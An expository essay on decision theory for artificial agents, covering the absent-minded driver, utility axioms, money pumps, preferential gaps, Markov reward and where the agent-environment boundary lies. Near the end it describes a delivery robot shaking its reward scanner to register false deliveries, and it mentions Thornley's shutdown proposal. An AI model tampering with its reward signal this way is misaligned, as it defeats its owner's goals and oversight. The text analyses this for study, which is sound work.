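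The driver can plan only one rule for both exits. "Always exit" yields 0 and "always continue" yields 1. But suppose he continues with probability p, and makes a fresh random choice at each exit. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Even a fair coin gives 1.25, which is better than either fixed rule.

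Randomising never helps in a finite MDP. It doesn't help the driver either if he tosses a coin once, in the bar, and follows one fixed rule all night, because his expected payoff is then an average of the fixed rules' payoffs, 0 and 1. Randomising at each decision on the road does help, because the same probability p applies twice on one trip and his expected payoff depends on p². Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result of Isbell's, that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed rule only if the agent is what they call absentminded, meaning that it may face the same situation twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

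The state "at an exit" lacks the Markov property, because the result of turning off depends on how many exits the driver has passed. The modeller can add that number to the state, and an agent who could use it would get a payoff of 4. This doesn't help the driver, because his choice can't depend on a number he doesn't have. He can't use a belief state either, since he would have to remember it from one exit to the next. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that MDPs and POMDPs both assume perfect recall.

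Some agents are designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues describe a system that recommends content on many phones and can't contact them during the day. The phones together count as one agent, but no phone has a record of what the others have shown. Under a fixed rule, every user would get the same content and the designers would learn little, so it is better to randomise. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add a medical system that looks for blood donors and must delete what it learns about the people it turns down. They also report that finding the best policy for such agents is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. A leading commercial solver they tried failed on all but tiny problems.

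### What to do at the exit

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan, to continue with probability 2/3, and comes to an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so three in five of all visits are to the first. If he therefore gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, and may now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

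0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to drop his plan, even though he always knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. The only plan he would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, and from the bar that plan is worth just 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, turning off now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he can't gain by departing from his plan. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, gets the same result by rewriting the problem so that no agent can face the same situation twice on one path. The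 driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to be the first to reach an exit.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to these papers, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) remain unconvinced. They ask why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should assume he would not do the same at the next, where his circumstances are identical. They also observe that Gilboa's two agents could settle on one always exiting and the other always continuing. This yields 2 on average, which the original driver can't achieve, so Gilboa's version is not quite the same problem.

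Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the driver's way of counting has to fit what he assumes about his choices at other exits. If he controls only his present action, he avoids a conflict with his plan by counting visits to exits, as in the 3/5 figure. If he takes his present choice as evidence that he chooses alike at every exit, past and future, he should count whole trips instead. Every trip reaches an exit, so his calculation is the same as it was in the bar, and he again gets 2/3. The conflict arose from counting visits while also letting him revise his choice for later exits. The expected-utility formula therefore requires an assumption about what the driver controls, which the story leaves open. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) similarly separates the story from its formal model and finds no contradiction in the story itself.

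### The modeller's model and the agent's

The robot with the noisy gauge used a transition model and an observation function to update its beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a "complete and correct model" of how the world behaves, so it doesn't matter whether we call the model the agent's or the modeller's, but in practice the agent's model can differ from the modeller's.

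Suppose the gauge is broken and reads "high" or "low" at random, but under the robot's model it is still right 80% of the time. After charging, working once and seeing "high", the robot assigns High a probability of 0.8 and works again. Under its model, the risk of going flat is 10%. A modeller who knows about the fault would put the probability of High at 0.5 and the risk at 25%. The robot's action is optimal under its own model, but it expects a return of 10.86 starting from High and gets 9.02 on average. With the correct model, it would charge after every working step and get 10.53.

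Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, build a definition of agency on this distinction. They look for a way to read the internal states of a machine with inputs and outputs as beliefs about some hidden state. The reading is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input arrives. If the outputs are also optimal given those beliefs and some reward function, the machine together with this reading counts as an agent. The test concerns only the machine, so the hidden state need not match anything in the real environment. Even a machine with no outputs, which influences nothing, can have a consistent reading in which its internal states influence the hidden state. The definition requires exact updating, so it excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule.

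The one-line definition doesn't specify whose transition model P is. If P is the robot's own model, the robot with the broken gauge picks the action with the highest expected utility and is an agent. If P is the better-informed modeller's, the robot picks a worse action and doesn't count as an agent. An ordinary thermostat has no model of its own, so P can only be the modeller's.

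## Utility, reward and the axioms behind them

The expected-utility formula takes its utilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives them from preferences that meet four consistency conditions, called axioms.

### The four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent prefers X if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and is indifferent if both hold. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

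1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.
4. Independence: for any Z and any p between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose that a parcel may arrive today, tomorrow or never, and the agent ranks the outcomes in that order. Continuity means that there is some probability of losing the parcel at which the agent is indifferent between certain delivery tomorrow and a gamble between delivery today and no delivery. For independence, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest imagining a coin that has already been tossed and covered. The agent gets Z if the coin landed heads, whatever it chooses, and its choice of X or Y if the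 coin landed tails. The choice matters only after tails, so it seems that an agent that prefers X to Y should choose X.

### What the theorem proves

Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The proof constructs u by assigning a utility of 1 to the best outcome, "today", and 0 to the worst, "never". If the agent is indifferent between "tomorrow" for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of "today" and a 30% chance of "never", then "tomorrow" has a utility of 0.7.

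Suppose the agent has to choose between two lotteries. The first is an even chance of "today" or "tomorrow", and the second is a 90% chance of "today" and a 10% chance of "never". By independence, we can replace "tomorrow" in the first lottery with the 70% gamble, so it amounts to a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 of "today", and otherwise "never". The agent prefers the second lottery because 0.9 is more than 0.85. These two figures are the lotteries' expected utilities.

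The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Utilities of 10, 17 and 20 would represent the same preferences, as would any others obtained by multiplying the original utilities by a positive number and adding a constant. It therefore means nothing to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, or that one agent's utility for an outcome is higher than another's.

The theorem starts from preferences, and u is a numerical summary of them, so the agent need not calculate anything. The theorem gives no reason to have such preferences. It also assumes preferences over every lottery, including lotteries the agent will never meet, which is much more information than a record of behaviour contains. Whether a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour is a separate problem.

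Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found many ways people's choices violate the axioms. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can pursue a coherent goal badly. This defends the axioms as an account of goals, though they still fail to describe how people choose.

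### Money pumps

The main argument that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms is that otherwise it can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a dean who has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The candidate prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and C to A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 less.

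A candidate who knows the offers in advance can avoid this. Suppose only the last swap costs money, and let A− be contract A with that cost attached. She can foresee that if she accepted B, she would then swap it for A−. She prefers C to A−, so she swaps A for C, refuses B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her pay at once for contract A and hear no more offers. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. If she refuses all three, she keeps A for free. At the last offer she would take C over A. At the second, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is choosing between A− and B, so she pays. The argument has these steps:

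1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. It prefers A to B by some margin, so it also prefers A− to B if the cost is small enough.
3. It knows all the offers in advance, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
4. What it is rational to choose at each offer depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach.
5. As long as it has made no irrational choice, the agent chooses rationally and trusts itself to go on doing so.
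6. The agent therefore takes A−, although it could have kept A for free.
7. If an informed and otherwise rational agent does this, its preferences are irrational.

One could object that the candidate can't secure A for free when she hears the first offer, because she knows that she would later swap it for C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is then rational, but argues that her preferences are at fault for putting her in this position. One could also object that "A− when A was available for free" is a different outcome from A−, and a worse one. Gustafsson replies that if we could distinguish outcomes without limit, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

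Step 4, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is harder to defend. An agent violates it by sticking to a plan because of what it gave up earlier, and some philosophers think an agent can escape the money pump this way.

### Gaps in preference

Completeness allows three attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second and being indifferent. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a fourth, a preferential gap, in which neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains another dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

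Suppose a collector with this gap can take the egg and a dollar now, or pass them up and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so she may pass up the egg and dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg either, so she may then take the egg. She ends up with the egg and no dollar, when she could have had both.

Unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, the collector can avoid losing, because her preferences permit the bad choices but don't require them. To rule those choices out, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she takes the album after passing up the egg and dollar.

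This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose it did. She has turned down X, the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, and the only remaining option, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both later options were therefore worse than X, so with foresight she would have taken X.

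Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative by the agent's own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with incoherent probabilities can accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence also assume completeness.

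John Wentworth once held that an agent with a gap in its preferences between mushroom and anchovy pizza could do perfectly well by refusing to trade either for the other. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that such an agent could do better, even by its original preferences, by committing itself to a more complete set. For example, suppose the collector has two utility functions, one favouring the egg and the other the album, and refuses any trade that either ranks as a loss. She holds the egg. Somebody offers her the album for it, and will then offer the egg and a dollar for the album. The function favouring the egg makes her refuse the first trade, and the one favouring the album would make her refuse the second, so she never gets the dollar. Both functions would favour committing to both trades, since she would end up with the egg and a dollar.

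In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that this veto rule leads to dominated strategies, but points out that it is only one rule for acting on incomplete preferences. The collector could instead compare whole plans and see that making both trades is better than making neither, without having to decide whether she prefers eggs to albums.

A collector who always takes the album after turning down the egg and dollar might still have taken the egg if nobody had offered her the dollar, so her choice doesn't show that she has come to prefer the album to the egg. Her choice depends on an offer that is no longer available, so she violates separability and has to remember that offer. Gustafsson would count this against her, since he rejects resolute planning as a way out of money pumps. But Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences,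 and an agent could follow his policy whether or not rationality permits it. The money pump therefore gives little reason to predict completeness. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but people can shut them down.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the usual version, a person makes two separate choices between lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets and prizes in millions of dollars.

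| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 12–100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice is between A, a certain million, and B, which offers a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people choose A. The second choice is between C, an 11% chance of one million, and D, a 10% chance of five million. Many of the same people choose D.

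No utility function is consistent with both choices, however cautious the person is about money. Let u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B requires u(1) > 0.1u(5) + 0.89u(1), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.1u(5). Choosing D over C requires the opposite, 0.1u(5) > 0.11u(1).

In the table, tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By independence, the prize on the 89 shared tickets should not affect the choice, so somebody who chooses A over B should also choose C over D. Savage at first gave the usual answers, but changed his mind after setting out the tickets this way.

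People who defend the usual answers can say that drawing ticket 1 is worse in B than in D, because in B the person has given up a certain million. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, the two zeros are different outcomes and the choices don't violate independence. This defence works only if it is rational to care about the difference, which is the same difficulty Gustafsson raised about "A− when A was available for free". Other theorists accept that the answers violate independence and conclude that rationality doesn't require it, and several alternatives to expected utility theory weaken or drop it.

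The case for independence is stronger if the draw happens in two stages. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven and, if so, lets the person choose between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. This choice is the same whether the other tickets would have paid a million or nothing. To carry out A she must take the million, and to carry out D she must gamble. If she would take the million, her plan to get D turns into C, which she likes less. Knowing this, she would pay a small sum in advance to bind herself to D, although she could get D for free by gambling when the time came. If she would gamble, she would likewise pay to bind herself to A. Again, she can avoid paying by sticking to her plan, but only if she lets the 89 tickets that can no longer win influence her choice. Independence and completeness therefore both depend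 on whether a rational agent may take account of outcomes it can no longer reach.

### From utility to reward

The axioms don't involve time. We can apply them to an agent that acts repeatedly by treating each whole history as an outcome, which gives every history a utility. This utility function is much less structured than the discounted sum of rewards in an MDP. Bowling and colleagues observe that we can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes in the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility, but each may depend on everything that has happened. A reward that depends only on the latest step, called a Markov reward, requires a further condition.

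Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose memorylessness, which requires that the past make no difference to how the agent ranks possible futures from its present state. Let t·h be the history that begins with step t and continues with h. Under memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over continuations the same way whether or not t comes first. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so

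u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The constant r(t) is the reward for the step, and the multiplier m(t) acts as a discount factor. The multiplier can vary from step to step and can be greater than 1.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a similar equation from preferences over pairs consisting of a starting state and a policy. He assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or the earlier history, and adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four:

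- The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from its starting state, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- Taking an action doesn't reverse the agent's preference between two plans for what to do afterwards. Pitis calls this dynamic consistency.
- If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then another, the utility approaches that of following the first policy forever as n grows.

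The discount factor can then depend on the state and action. It can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis gives an example in which a fixed discount factor fails. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Walking the low path forever is worth 100 to the agent, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb. If jumping at once from the middle path is worth 80 and taking one more step first is worth 70, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so walking there forever is worth −20. If the corresponding figures for the high path are 70 and 60, the reward for a step there is −3 and walking there forever is worth −30. These totals, which match those Pitis reports, put the high path below the middle one, although the agent prefers the high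 path. He proves that no fixed γ below 1 avoids this.

Variable discounting fits the figures. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875, so walking there forever is worth 0 and taking one more step before jumping is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. A step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, so walking forever is worth 50 and taking one more step before jumping is worth 60.

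A fixed discount factor can still give the right optimal policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is an MDP whose optimal values equal the true utilities of acting optimally. But this MDP may rank suboptimal policies wrongly, as in the cliff example. That could mislead an agent that has to choose between them, though not one that finds the optimal policy.

Bowling and colleagues use a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to test Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of an expected sum of rewards. The axiom requires that putting step t before two continuations, A and B, multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They express this using lotteries alone. The agent must be indifferent between these two:

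- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, the reward for t is 2 and γ(t) is 0.9. Then t·A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and t·B is worth 2. The first lottery is worth 11/1.9, and the second is worth the same, (2 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are even gambles, and the agent doesn't mind which continuation the extra step delays.

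Preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four exactly when a Markov reward and a discount factor for each step together represent them. The main conditions in these papers differ in how much they restrict the multiplier.

| Condition added to the four axioms | What it requires | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change the ranking of futures | Rewards with any positive multipliers |
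| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step never strengthens a preference between futures | Rewards with multipliers from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | An earlier step leaves the strength of each preference unchanged | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | A number for the last state minus one for the first |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate path-obliviousness by contrasting chess, where only the result counts, with figure skating, where the whole performance does. They also point out that one can treat a fixed discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the process ends after each step, which turns the discounted sum into a plain one. But this chance has to be the same for every step, which these conditions don't require. Pitis knew of no direct argument from general axioms of rationality to the MDP with a fixed discount factor. The formula's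 usual objective is therefore a special case, which a modeller needs to justify for the task.

Single-number rewards also depend on the assumptions of the original axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these assumptions exclude goals whose values the agent can't compare or measure on one scale. For instance, if a taxi should never accept any extra risk of a crash to save time, there is no break-even level of risk, so continuity fails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness, and derives rewards that are lists of numbers. The agent compares the totals of the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties.

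A fixed limit on risk can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as it can, with at most a 10% chance of its battery going flat. Plan A delivers five parcels with a 10% chance of a flat battery, and plan B delivers ten with a 20% chance. Only A is acceptable. Now suppose the trip is cancelled if a coin lands heads. A then delivers 2.5 parcels on average with a 5% risk, and B delivers 5 with a 10% risk. Both are acceptable and B is better, so mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that such constrained goals fall outside the reward hypothesis because they aren't preferences of the required kind. Someone who thinks the limit is a reasonable goal could take the example as a counterexample to the hypothesis.

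### Tasks that no reward picks out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask what a designer can convey to a learning agent through reward. They assume the designer has a task in mind before choosing a reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They prove that each of these types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

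One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. In a simpler version, a robot on a ring of cells can move left or right. The designer wants "always left" and "always right" to be the only optimal policies, and the state records only the robot's cell. Each policy visits every cell, so if both are optimal, both moves must be optimal in every cell. But then any policy that mixes the two moves is optimal too, including one that moves back and forth between two cells forever.

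Making one policy slightly better than the other doesn't help. If "always right" isn't optimal, the robot can improve on it by moving left in at least one cell and right everywhere else, which is one of the mixtures the designer wanted to exclude.

To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could make exactly optimal. Rewards could express a smaller proportion of the sets as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists.

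The usual reply is to enlarge the state. On the ring, the state would also include the robot's previous move, if any. The reward is 1 for the first move and for every move that repeats the previous one, and 0 for a reversal. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never reverses gets a return of 10, and any reversal lowers it. An optimal robot can choose its first direction freely, or toss a coin for it, but must then keep going the same way.

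The same method works for some goals that involve risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. It wants a high average total with low variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty for each unit of variance is more than two units of reward. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first number. Once the state includes that number, a Markov reward can favour the opposite choice.

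This reply succeeds, but it makes the reward hypothesis depend on the choice of state. In the original ring, the designer's preferences violate memorylessness, because whether a robot should go left depends on which way it came. The larger state fixes this by including the previous move, but it triples the number of states, since that move can be left, right or none. For goals that depend on more of the past, the modeller may need to record nearly the whole history, which adds many more states. Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by a reward with several components, though Bowling and colleagues note that this gives up at least one of their axioms.

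### Utility and the reward signal

A reward can be just a number that a modeller assigns to a step, or it can be a signal that the agent receives, as in the coin game. A utility function can value states of the world that the agent never observes, but a reward signal can depend only on what the device or person sending it detects.

Suppose the delivery robot's scanner gives a reward of 1 for each parcel left at a house, while the owner cares whether the customer gets it. Thieves take 20% of parcels left on the porch and 5% of those left at the side door. Walking to the side door lowers both reward and utility by 0.05. The reward is 1 for the porch and 0.95 for the side door, so a robot that maximises reward uses the porch. The owner's expected utility is 0.8 for the porch and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the side door. A robot that knows the theft rates and maximises this utility uses the side door,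 even though it never perceives whether a parcel is stolen.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that the agent can evaluate from its own observations from goals that belong to a designer, who may observe more. In the second case, their theorem applies to the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations, and the designer sends the resulting reward to the agent. If customers report missing parcels, the owner can subtract a point for each theft, which makes the side door the best choice under that reward. The robot may still need the owner's reports, or some record of them, to predict its reward.

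Abel and colleagues note that designers also sometimes add rewards as "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn faster, rather than to state the goal. For example, a designer might reward the robot for each metre it moves towards a house without caring about the distance for its own sake. The choice of U therefore matters even when the owner and the robot seem to share a goal, since in the porch example the best action under the owner's utility differs from the best action under the original signal. The difference becomes more serious if the robot can interfere with the scanner.

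## Choosing where the agent ends

A modeller would normally count the scanner that sends the delivery robot its reward as part of the environment, even if it sits inside the robot's casing. The usual reason, which Sutton and Barto give in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment.

### The control rule

Anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside it, even if the agent can affect it. The delivery robot affects its battery at every step, but it can't set the charge to any level, so the battery is outside the agent. The motors are outside too, because the robot can choose a voltage but not how far the wheels turn on a wet floor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors in the environment, along with the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal.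 The agent is therefore usually smaller than the body that carries it. One body can also hold several agents. If one part of a robot chooses which house to visit and another part steers, the choice of house is part of the steering agent's state.

It is less clear which side of the boundary memory belongs on. The chapter allows a state to include memories of past sensations, and an action to consist of choosing what to think about. For the robot with the noisy gauge, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra counted the part that updates beliefs as one of the agent's two parts. But the policy can't set those beliefs arbitrarily, because Bayes' rule fixes them once the reading arrives. Applied strictly, the control rule leaves only the policy inside the agent and makes the belief a state that the policy receives. The optimality equation already treated beliefs as states, so both boundaries give the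 same choice of actions.

Sutton and Barto place reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. They do so even if a circuit in the agent's body computes the reward and the agent knows how the circuit works. If the agent could set its reward to any number, the reward would no longer favour one way of behaving over another.

Putting the reward computation outside the agent doesn't protect it from manipulation, though. Suppose the robot can shake its scanner so that it registers three parcels at every step, without using any charge. Shaking it forever returns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, more than twice the 13.79 from actual deliveries, so shaking is the optimal action. The rule still places the scanner in the environment, because the robot can influence the reading but can't set it to any number it chooses.

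### Control and knowledge

Sutton and Barto write that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The cube is part of their environment however well they understand it.

If the boundary separated what the agent knows from what it doesn't, an agent with a complete and correct transition model would have no environment, and the theory of known MDPs would have no subject matter. The boundary would also move whenever the agent learned something new. Suppose two delivery robots have identical batteries, but one has the right failure rate and the other is guessing. Both can do exactly the same things to their batteries, so it would be strange to call one battery part of its robot and the other part of the environment.

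An agent can also have control without knowledge, as when a robot can pull either of two levers but doesn't know what they do. The choice of lever belongs to the agent, and the effects belong in P, where the robot's ignorance appears as uncertain probabilities.

### Sticks and notebooks

The rule gives an answer only once somebody has specified the actions. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of destination. Readers have to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the modeller is free to choose. The chapter tends to support free choice, since it allows different boundaries for different purposes and notes that in practice the boundary follows from the states, actions and rewards the modeller has selected.

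*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* recounts the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person's means of acting and observing, depending on the activity. The paper credits Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What is an agent?* (2020) with the observation that we might plausibly draw the agent's boundary with the stick inside or outside.

Under the control rule, whether a stick is part of the agent depends on how reliably its tip follows the intention of the person holding it. If they grip a rigid stick firmly, a modeller can list the tip's positions as the actions and ignore the wrist. If they hold it loosely, or it bends, each hand movement leads to a range of tip positions, so the stick has to go into the transition model. A strict reading of the rule would exclude even the firmly held stick, since it already excludes the hand. Counting the stick or the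 steering wheel as part of the agent requires a looser reading, on which control only has to be reliable enough for the task.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised the same problem for memory in 1998. In their example, Inga remembers the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so his thinking extends beyond his skull. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) reviews the debate that followed. The best-known objection, from Adams and Aizawa, is that a thing can be coupled to a mind without being part of it.

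The control rule doesn't settle that dispute, because it isn't a rule about minds. It is also hard to apply to this case. Otto has, if anything, more control over his notebook than Inga has over her memory, since he can write down any address he likes and cross it out again, while she can't forget one by deciding to. But Otto writes with his hand, which is outside the agent, so on the strict reading both the notebook and the memory are outside too.

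Counting the notebook as part of the agent or part of the environment often makes no difference to expected utility. The absent-minded driver's best plan was worth only 4/3 because he couldn't tell the two exits apart. If he can make a pencil mark on the dashboard when he passes the first exit, he can get home every time, for a payoff of 4. A modeller can treat the mark as part of the driver's memory or as a fact about the car that he observes. Treating it as a fact about the car requires adding "make a mark" to the list of actions, but the plan and the payoff are the same.

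Harutyunyan and colleagues think the clean boundary between agent and environment comes from the Markov assumption. Without it, actions such as writing a note or tidying a workbench help to build the state that later decisions depend on. They argue that reward maximisation explains such actions badly. Writing a note brings no immediate reward, and a learner that relies on the Bellman equation treats whatever its state leaves out as noise, so it discovers the benefit of notes slowly and partly by luck. They propose a second principle, "coherence", a drive towards a good coupling between agent and environment. They sketch a mathematics for it that uses complex numbers, and leave the full theory for later work.

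This argument is stronger about learning than about value. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that note-taking may well maximise reward. Once the state includes the pencil mark, the optimality equation assigns marking a value as it does any other action. But someone has to think of including the mark, and the equation doesn't help with that.

### A robot with a faulty controller

Moving the line between agent and environment changed nothing important in the dashboard mark example, but it matters more when a choice can fail to have its intended effect. Suppose one part of the delivery robot issues commands and another, the controller, carries them out. When the charge is Low, the controller responds to one in ten "charge" commands by carrying out "work" instead. The battery behaves as before, and γ is 0.9.

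Suppose first that the controller is outside the agent, so that the actions are commands. Issuing "charge" in Low now earns 0.2 parcels on average. It leads to High with probability 0.9, to Low with probability 0.05 and to Flat with probability 0.05. If the robot issues "work" in High and "charge" in Low, then

V(High) = 2 + 0.45 V(High) + 0.45 V(Low)

V(Low) = 0.2 + 0.81 V(High) + 0.045 V(Low)

The solution gives values of 12.44 for High and 10.76 for Low. Issuing "work" once in Low would be worth 2 + 0.45 × 10.76, or about 6.84, which is less than 10.76, so requesting a charge is better. No rule for issuing commands does better than this one, even if it randomises or remembers every past fault.

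If the controller is counted as part of the agent, the actions are what the machine actually does. The machine then follows a randomised policy that charges in Low nine times in ten and works otherwise. This policy is still worth 12.44 from High, but the model also contains a policy that always charges in Low, which is worth 13.79. The machine falls short by 1.35, though it delivers the same parcels and runs flat just as often as it did under the other description. By the one-line definition, the machine is therefore not an agent, although the part of it that issues commands is.

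The gap widens if a worse fault makes the controller turn every "charge" into "work". The machine then always works, for a value of 6.61 from High. That is the best the agent can do if the controller is part of the environment, because both commands have the same effect, but it is less than half of what the agent could get if the controller is part of the agent. An agent with only one option is always optimal, and the more of a machine we assign to the environment, the fewer ways the agent has to go wrong.

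The control rule applies only once we have decided what to call the agent, so it can't determine which description to use. The part that issues commands has no power over the controller, so for that part the controller is environment. An engineer who starts from the whole machine will count the controller's output as the machine's own action. The choice depends on what someone wants to find out. A programmer who writes the command software has to take the fault as given, and should aim for 12.44. An owner who is thinking of replacing the controller needs to know that a sound one would add 1.35 from a full battery.

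An unreliable notebook has the same effect. If the pencil mark rubs off before the second exit one time in ten, the driver's best plan is to continue at an unmarked exit and turn off at a marked one. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which is the best he can do if the mark counts as part of the car but falls short of the best possible 4 if it counts as part of him.

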